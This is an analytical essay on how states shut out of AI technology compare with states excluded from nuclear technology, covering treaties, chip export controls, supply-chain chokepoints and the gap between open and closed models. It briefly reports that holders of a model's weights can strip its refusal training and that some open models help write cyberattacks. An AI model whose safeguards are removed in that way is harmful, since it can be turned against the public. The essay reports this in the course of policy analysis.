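# How AI differs from nuclear technology in the options open to excluded states

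## What is an excluded state, and what did such states do about nuclear technology?

An excluded state is one to which others deliberately deny a technology, its inputs, its use or permission to develop it. Nuclear weapons have the longest record of such denial. A 1968 treaty lets five states keep them and commits nearly all others not to acquire them, and for half a century the main exporters of nuclear equipment have withheld it from buyers they distrust. Some states are now denied artificial intelligence (AI) technology too. The United States restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it cut even close allies off from two of the most capable AI models at the time.

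### How nuclear exclusion works

No state can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enriching uranium requires centrifuges or similar equipment. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the spent fuel. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, wrote in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023 that knowledge of how to build the bomb soon spread despite official secrecy. The rules therefore focus on material and equipment.

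Their legal core is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a state that first tested later cannot qualify. Five states do, according to a US Department of Energy booklet (2021): the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949; since succeeded by Russia), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964).

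Under Article I, the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Most states other than the five therefore consented to their own exclusion on these terms, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

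The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but their review conferences have struggled since. The latest, in May 2026, deadlocked over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed over a single regional issue, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses checks called safeguards to establish whether the non-nuclear parties keep their promise. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency compares what a state has declared with everything else it knows about that state's nuclear programme, plans and carries out inspections, and draws a conclusion about whether any material has gone missing from peaceful use. The system was weak at detecting activities that states did not declare. In the 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had run a hidden weapons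 programme and that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. In response, it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025).

Inspections still depend on the inspected state's consent. In June 2026 the agency's board ordered Iran to account for its enriched uranium, a year after Israeli and US attacks on its enrichment plants. Until then, Iran had not told the agency what had happened to the uranium or let inspectors back into the bombed sites, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

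Exporting countries also set their own controls. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, and the next year seven supplier governments began to meet in London. Those meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments and two sets of guidelines (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The first set covers goods made specially for nuclear use. These goods are on a "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards in the buyer's country (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG FAQ*). Since 1992 a non-nuclear-weapon state has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can buy them. The suppliers added the second set that same year, after they learned that Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed ones.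 It covers dual-use items such as certain valves, pumps and lasers.

The group has no treaty, no secretariat and no power to license anything. Each government decides on its own exports. The arrangement depends on members telling each other which requests they have refused. A government that receives a request another member has already refused consults that member first, so that a buyer cannot shop around. Reitmann reports that this exchange has declined as relations among the members have worsened.

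Developing countries have long complained that the guidelines keep them from civilian nuclear power. The group replies that its members' refusals have almost all been to countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. That is the suppliers' own account, though Reitmann adds that two United Nations reviews in 2022 contained no evidence of needless harm to peaceful trade. In 2008 the United States led the group to exempt India, which powerful members wanted as a partner, from its requirement for full safeguards. In exchange, India kept up its moratorium on nuclear tests, separated its civilian plants from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to the IAEA.

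### Four responses

States on the wrong side of these rules answered in four ways.

- Hedging means deliberately keeping latency, which is the ability to build a capability quickly without yet having built it, while postponing the decision to build. Japan has done this in plain view for decades.
- Defiance means building openly against the wishes or rules of the excluding states, as India did with its test of 1974.
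- Covert procurement means obtaining denied goods or knowledge by deception, smuggling or theft. Iraq did so when it diverted imported industrial equipment to its secret weapons programme.
- Bargaining means trading restraint, resources or cooperation for access, security or other benefits. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil for economic and security assistance.

The political scientist Vipin Narang, whose book NDU Press (2024) reviewed, classifies states' strategies a little differently. He distinguishes sprinting (an open dash for the bomb), hiding, hedging, and "sheltered pursuit", in which a state builds under the protection of a superpower. Sprinting is close to defiance, and hiding usually involves covert procurement. Bargaining is missing because his theory covers how states seek the bomb, and a state that trades its option away has stopped seeking it. Narang's work does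 show how common hedging is. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he names Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran as examples, and complains that researchers have neglected such states by studying only those that end up with a weapon.

In practice, states have combined these responses. Samuels and Schoff describe Japan's options for acquiring nuclear weapons quickly as viable and unconcealed. A study from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, argues that Tokyo uses this hedge to bargain, with the unspoken possibility of a Japanese bomb giving the United States a reason to strengthen its security guarantees. India defied the suppliers in 1974 and made a deal with them thirty-four years later.

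### Why so few states built the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than forecasters expected in the 1960s. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, and a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight likely newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built the bomb, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, although they had the engineers to do so.

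Robichaud argues in his *Asterisk* essay that the number of nuclear-armed states is low mainly because most governments decided the bomb was not worth having. Alliances made it less useful, since the United States and the Soviet Union each offered to protect allies on condition that they renounce nuclear weapons. Export controls, inspections, sanctions and the occasional air strike made it harder and riskier to pursue. Over time a norm against acquiring the bomb took hold, and Robichaud suspects that it mattered more than the other factors. Controls alone did not stop determined governments from getting the bomb, even in poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea.

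Robichaud acknowledges the risk of oversimplifying, and the causes are hard to separate. Export controls, for example, may be why a government finds the bomb too expensive. Even so, supply controls are only part of the explanation, which complicates any comparison with AI. Most governments could renounce nuclear weapons because they had little use for them. AI has civilian uses almost everywhere, so an excluded state has much stronger reasons to want it, and keeping it excluded depends more on chokepoints (inputs made by few enough suppliers that they can deny them to others).

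### What a state can lose in AI

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Both take compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Both matter to an excluded state, because a model it cannot run is of little use to it. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model may lose that status within a year.

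Other states can exclude a state from AI to three degrees. Denial of inputs stops it from getting chips or the machines that make them. Denial of use stops it from running someone else's model or accessing it over the internet. Prohibition of development forbids it to build such a model, whatever chips it owns.

The nuclear rules contain the first and third degrees: the Nuclear Suppliers Group withholds inputs, and Article II of the NPT prohibits the weapon itself. Article I also rules out any arrangement like renting out a bomb, so allies receive protection instead. For AI only the first two degrees exist, since no treaty forbids a state from training a frontier model. Some scholars have proposed rules that would come closer to such a ban. One proposal is an "NPT+", which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes as a mixture of limited proliferation of advanced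 AI, norms for its use and sharing of its benefits.

China is excluded mainly in the first degree, because American rules limit the chips it can buy. Its use of the best American models is also in doubt because of American fears that its military and intelligence services would misuse them. China still has substantial computing power, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) puts the combined share of the United States and China at more than two thirds of the world's compute. Heavily sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea are worse placed, because general trade embargoes cover both chips and online services, and they have no comparable industry at home. US allies can buy chips and have faced only the second degree of exclusion. The order of June 2026 covered Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off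 from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). Washington soon lifted it, but the US commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

A state's place on this scale does not determine how much it can do. China, for example, faces more denial than any of those allies but has far more compute.

The AI restrictions also lack anything like the NPT's bargain. An excluded state has signed nothing, has received no promise of civilian technology and has no agreed procedure for getting its access back. One reason is technical. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power station can run on imported fuel without giving its owner the means to make bomb material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries built on that separation. They see no such separation in AI, where the system that helps a chemist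 design a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the nuclear separation, since the NPT permits national enrichment and reprocessing plants, which bring a hedging state close to a weapon. But the separation is still real enough that suppliers could offer reactors while refusing bombs, whereas a supplier of AI chips has no equally safe product to offer.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

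Differences of this kind have led many critics to dismiss the comparison. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear record for lessons about governing AI. They fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The differences that recur across the works are that AI is software and easy to miss, that it advances fast, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

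Hatz finds the analogy useful in three ways despite these differences. Its vocabulary of deterrence and arms races helps analysts state exactly where AI departs from the nuclear case. The radical plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy make equally ambitious plans for AI discussable. Analysts can also use the nuclear record to see what will fail. If a policy worked for uranium because uranium is physical, scarce and radioactive, anyone who wants to apply it to AI knows which property to look for. Several of the works, for example, abandon the idea of monitoring software and turn to chips as the nearest thing to fissile material. One of them, by Sastry and colleagues, notes that this parallel is limited because chips give off no radiation to detect and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights.

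Hatz's sample is biased towards this conclusion. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so the 43 were unlikely to include work by anyone who thought the comparison worthless. However, the argument about differences does not depend on the count, because it applies even to a single well-chosen comparison.

The four areas are also limited to problems for those who would write the rules, and states that would be subject to the rules appear mostly as an obstacle. An exception is the work on the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have taken control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

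## Can AI chips be withheld as enriched uranium and plutonium are?

Denying a foreign programme an input works best when the input has no substitute, few others sell it, and the seller can tell where it goes. Enriched uranium and plutonium come close to meeting all three conditions. Advanced AI chips have fewer makers than most nuclear equipment, but slower chips can substitute for faster ones, and businesses everywhere want to buy advanced chips, which makes them harder to track.

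### What a bomb needs and what a training run needs

The IAEA measures fissile material in "significant quantities". Each is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacture. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At the 90% enrichment typical of weapons, the uranium would fit in a two-litre bottle.

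A state cannot make up for low-grade nuclear material by using more of it. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, and no quantity of it will produce a nuclear explosion.

AI has no such threshold, because training takes a quantity of arithmetic that many kinds of chip can perform. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, took 10²⁶ operations as the mark of a frontier training run, since several governments then planned extra scrutiny above that level. Nvidia's H200, a chip that the United States now lets China buy under licence, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of the peak. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

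- one chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days;
- the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

These chips draw about 700 watts each, or some 22 megawatts in total, not counting cooling. They fill thousands of servers, so nobody could steal them all at once, the way a thief might steal enough plutonium for a bomb.

Those 32,000 chips are nevertheless a tiny part of what the industry makes. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If each chip brought in $100,000, including the networking equipment sold with it, Nvidia would be selling about 4.3 million chips a year at that rate, and 32,000 would be less than 1% of them. The $100,000 is a deliberately high guess, and a lower figure would make the share smaller still. Suppliers would have to keep leakage below that share to prevent even one such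 run a year.

However, a run of 10²⁶ operations may not keep a state at the frontier. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030. On the assumptions above, that would take about 64 million chips, which no smuggler could supply. But better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability requires. The amount of compute worth denying therefore changes from year to year, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1970.

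Slower chips can also do the same work if there are more of them or they run for longer. If training a model takes 32,000 chips 90 days, a state whose chips are a quarter as fast could use 128,000 of them for 90 days, or 32,000 for a year. It would use more electricity and have difficulty making so many chips work together, but it would get its model. The Chinese electronics company Huawei sells a system that works this way, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its own chips. According to a press report that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to the commerce secretary, White House officials found that it performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

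Withholding chips can still hurt a state that has already acquired some, because chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A state that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying or making them. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that obtains enough of it once has it for good.

### Who makes the chips

Four steps in the supply chain matter most to a state that wants to withhold chips.

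| Step | What it contributes | Leading firms | Governments with most say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced kind | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | Plants that turn silicon wafers into processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea, United States |
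| Design | Circuit layouts, and software for programming the chips | Nvidia (United States) | United States |

Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the nuclear list includes ordinary industrial goods, which were bound to have many makers, while the chip figures cover only the most advanced kinds of technology. But ASML's monopoly has no counterpart in the nuclear trade, where several countries have built their own centrifuges.

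The United States appears in every row because it claims authority well beyond its borders. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology or tools can need an American licence. TSMC's plants depend on such tools. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made by its San Diego subsidiary, and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch government to stop exports of these machines to China in 2019. American export rules have also listed high-bandwidth memory separately since December 2024, so a Chinese firm that can make processors may still lack the memory they need.

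A government does not control a step in the supply chain just because the firm or the factory is on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records where each supplier has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced in Vietnam. Vietnam could disrupt production of those four, but a foreign parent company could move it elsewhere.

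The Nuclear Suppliers Group needs 48 governments to act alike, while restricting advanced chips requires cooperation from perhaps five, including Japan, which supplies chipmaking machines and materials. Agreement is easier to reach among so few governments, but a change in US policy also matters far more.

### Counting chips and finding them

An inspector can weigh nuclear material and measure its enrichment. Chips give off no radiation, but they are separate, complex products, so a manufacturer can give each one a unique number. Belfield proposes a registry of these numbers for the most advanced chips, with a record of every change of owner and random audits.

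In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a fuller scheme in which governments would "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would keep watch between visits. The destruction of obsolete chips would be verified so that nobody could quietly resell them.

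Unlike uranium, AI chips could be designed to stop working in forbidden countries. A chip can measure how long signals take to reach it from several known landmarks and so work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Its firmware, the basic code that operates the hardware, could then disable the chip if it had crossed a forbidden border. A state that obtained such chips by deception would still have to defeat this lock before using them, an obstacle that stolen plutonium does not present.

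Much of this, like IAEA inspections, depends on cooperation from the countries where the chips go. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily, which is plausible for the very largest sites. But a building that draws 22 megawatts looks like many ordinary data centres, and a photograph of its roof cannot show whose chips are inside or what they are used for.

Civilian demand makes tracking harder still. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few peaceful uses, mainly in research reactors and some recycled fuel, so refusing to sell them harms very few legitimate buyers. Advanced chips go mostly to ordinary businesses, and the company that sells them loses money whenever its government blocks a sale, which gives it a strong reason to lobby against controls. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), in *The Ring of Global Compute and the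 Limits of Chip Export Controls*, recounts how Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep the Chinese market open.

### The dispute over excludability

Economists call a resource excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI has no excludable input comparable to fissile material. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and says such a cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get without them. It argues that chips do not meet this condition, because smugglers already bring them into China and Chinese firms may eventually match foreign suppliers. It adds that better algorithms and system designs can improve performance without more chips.

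Fissile material fails the same test. Plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured products, though the AI Frontiers essay calls them specialised minerals that are not widely available. Pakistan and North Korea made their own, and nuclear controls only delayed them. The essay says chip controls can also delay competitors, giving the controlling country time before they catch up. It doesn't estimate how much time, although the case for or against the controls depends heavily on the answer.

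A better argument in the essay is that a state gains more from partial success with AI chips than with nuclear material. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A state with half the uranium needed for a bomb has no weapon, but a state with half the chips it wanted can still have a useful AI industry. The essay also argues that if cheap or open models are good enough for most business and military work, states have less reason to collect restricted chips. They would still need chips of some kind to run those models on a large scale.

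Hendrycks and colleagues argue the opposite, citing the importance of compute. They report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and compare this with the way the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The correlation supports their view that a developer with far less compute will struggle to lead, but it does not rule out that developer reaching the level the leaders passed a year or two earlier. The comparison with yield also overlooks that, for a state without nuclear weapons, getting enough material for a first bomb matters much more than the size of the explosion.

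*Superintelligence Strategy* has a narrower aim than its comparison of chips to uranium suggests. It proposes keeping chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and restraining a great power such as China mainly by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give it dominance. The essay in AI Frontiers takes its main evidence from China, which has engineers, money and a chip industry of its own. Much of the disagreement disappears once the target is specified, because North Korea has no realistic way to replace 32,000 advanced chips that it can't buy or smuggle in, whereas China has several.

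Belfield draws on the nuclear parallel to propose a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states that let an international agency certify their regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. An excluded state would know what it had to do to gain access. Belfield says the case for the agreement depends on compute continuing to drive progress. The case weakens if larger training runs stop improving models, if algorithms improve a great deal, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites. It also assumes that the states with the chips will apply the same rule to everyone, and American policy since 2022 gives little reason to expect that.

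### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell just outside the limits. The bureau tightened the limits a year later and extended the licence requirement to other countries through which chips might reach China.

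In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences and restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says the Commerce Department admitted a year later that this abrupt suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence.

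Policy on direct sales to China changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By December it had decided to approve sales of the much stronger H200. Reports quoted by the House Select Committee on China suggest that Huawei's progress helped persuade officials. If so, an excluded state gained access to better chips partly by showing that it had become less dependent on them.

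According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), a January 2026 rule required the exporter to show that the sale would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers. It also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. These conditions are light by nuclear standards, since China did not have to open its AI programme to inspection.

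H200 exports started slowly, and in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the chip, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because Beijing approved imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had to keep most of their American-licensed allowances, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers took over much of the home market. FDD also sees a danger in the licensed sales, because they ease China's chip shortage while it switches to its own chips.

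On 19 November 2026 it became public that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips matched the H200, they would be enough for about 27 of the 32,000-chip runs at once. However, approved chips are not necessarily delivered. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper range, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, those sales amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, enough for two to three such runs.

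A stricter rule took effect on the day of the disclosure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200s reach that limit, and they would need more than ten years to complete the run in the example. The limit is the closest equivalent in the chip rules to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, but the bureau set it far below what a frontier training run requires.

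The rule also extends some degree of exclusion to more states. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia may get chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one. The bureau threatens import restrictions and a worse status in its licensing system for governments that tolerate evasion.

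The rule also tightens control over fabrication plants. When an unapproved designer orders an advanced processor, the plant must presume the chip is a restricted AI chip, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. This makes it harder for a state to design chips at home and have them made abroad. At the same time, the bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

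Congress may restrict chip sales further. The AI Overwatch Act began in December 2025 as a plan to notify lawmakers of chip sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a chip-export bill 42 to 2 the next month, despite opposition in the White House. Congressional leaders have now agreed to attach the Overwatch Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It was not yet law as of 4 December 2026.

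## How much do freely downloadable models give a state that has been shut out?

A state that cannot get 32,000 advanced chips can still get a model that someone else trained. Many companies, most prominently Chinese ones, publish the weights of their models, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Nuclear suppliers never did anything comparable. Unlike a government giving away a warhead, a company that publishes weights gives up nothing physical, and every recipient can make more copies.

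### What a download contains

A state that downloads a model's weights skips training, the most expensive step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 1,900 H200 chips, averaging 40% of their peak speed, would take 90 days to do the same training.

A state that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer withdraw the model, ban users or monitor private copies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo that training easily. Some models refuse few harmful requests to begin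 with. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ten tasks in writing software attacks, the model refused none of them, according to the center's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Most of what went into making the model stays with the developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. A state can still fine-tune a downloaded model by training it a little further on, say, texts in its own language or military manuals. But it cannot repeat the original training or learn from the weights alone how to build the next version. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its data and training code along with its model.

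The state also has to find its own chips. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding a single copy of the model takes about 20 of them.

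Serving a whole population takes far more. Suppose that a model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of one), at two operations per parameter, and that a chip averages a tenth of its peak speed, because it spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Suppose also that a million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, which is modest for software that carries out office tasks by itself. Then:

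- one H200 produces 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 50 billion) = 1,000 tokens a second;
- the million users need 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1.2 million tokens a second, or about 1,200 chips.

At that rate, serving about 27 million users would take as many chips as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A few dozen smuggled chips could meet the needs of an intelligence agency but not those of a national economy. A state with few chips can fall back on smaller models, though these perform less well. Mozilla reports that on the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The best open model of any size trailed the top model by only three points.

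### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell only hosted access. The best models are closed, and estimates of how far open models trail them range from about three to ten months.

The newest figures are also among the lowest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis index, which scores models from different years on one scale. It measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days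 behind.

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combined many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index and re-estimated the index on many random resamples of the scores to measure the uncertainty. This estimate uses a lenient test that counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it did better in at least 5% of the resamples. The average rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average at three months for 2023 to October 2025.

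CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and then used a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. The size of the gap varies across individual scores. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released eight weeks before GLM-5.2.

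| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Advanced high-school mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 |

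Both models get nearly full marks in mathematics, so that test can no longer separate them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so developers cannot have tuned their models to its questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low, because public tests can understate the lag and leading companies do not always release their best models. For practical work, six months is probably a better estimate than three.

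Governments have studied hacking most closely. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

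*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by the British and American institutes, gives a better idea of what such a lag means. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When asked to exploit 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did in an average of 20 cases.

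### Whether an older model is good enough

A lag of a given number of months leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose median guess in *On Kimi K3* put that model six months behind, remarks that "the months are denser now". Mozilla expresses the lag in terms of task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. On that measure, an excluded state relying on open models can't use AI for tasks between the two limits, and both limits keep rising.

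Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, argues that such gaps could decide competition. Firms with weaker AI would lose business to firms with stronger AI, as already happens in high-speed financial trading, where traders pay heavily to be microseconds faster. Governments would struggle to handle many AI-written legal claims and regulatory filings. A country whose attackers had better AI than its defenders would be less safe. Leicht admits that all this is uncertain. His main example also comes from a market where being slightly faster wins the whole trade, and few industries work that way.

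Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) stresses how widely a society uses AI. On this view, a country can gain more by spreading cheap, specialised models through its economy than by owning the best one. Some evidence suggests that open models are good enough for this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, though the count excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

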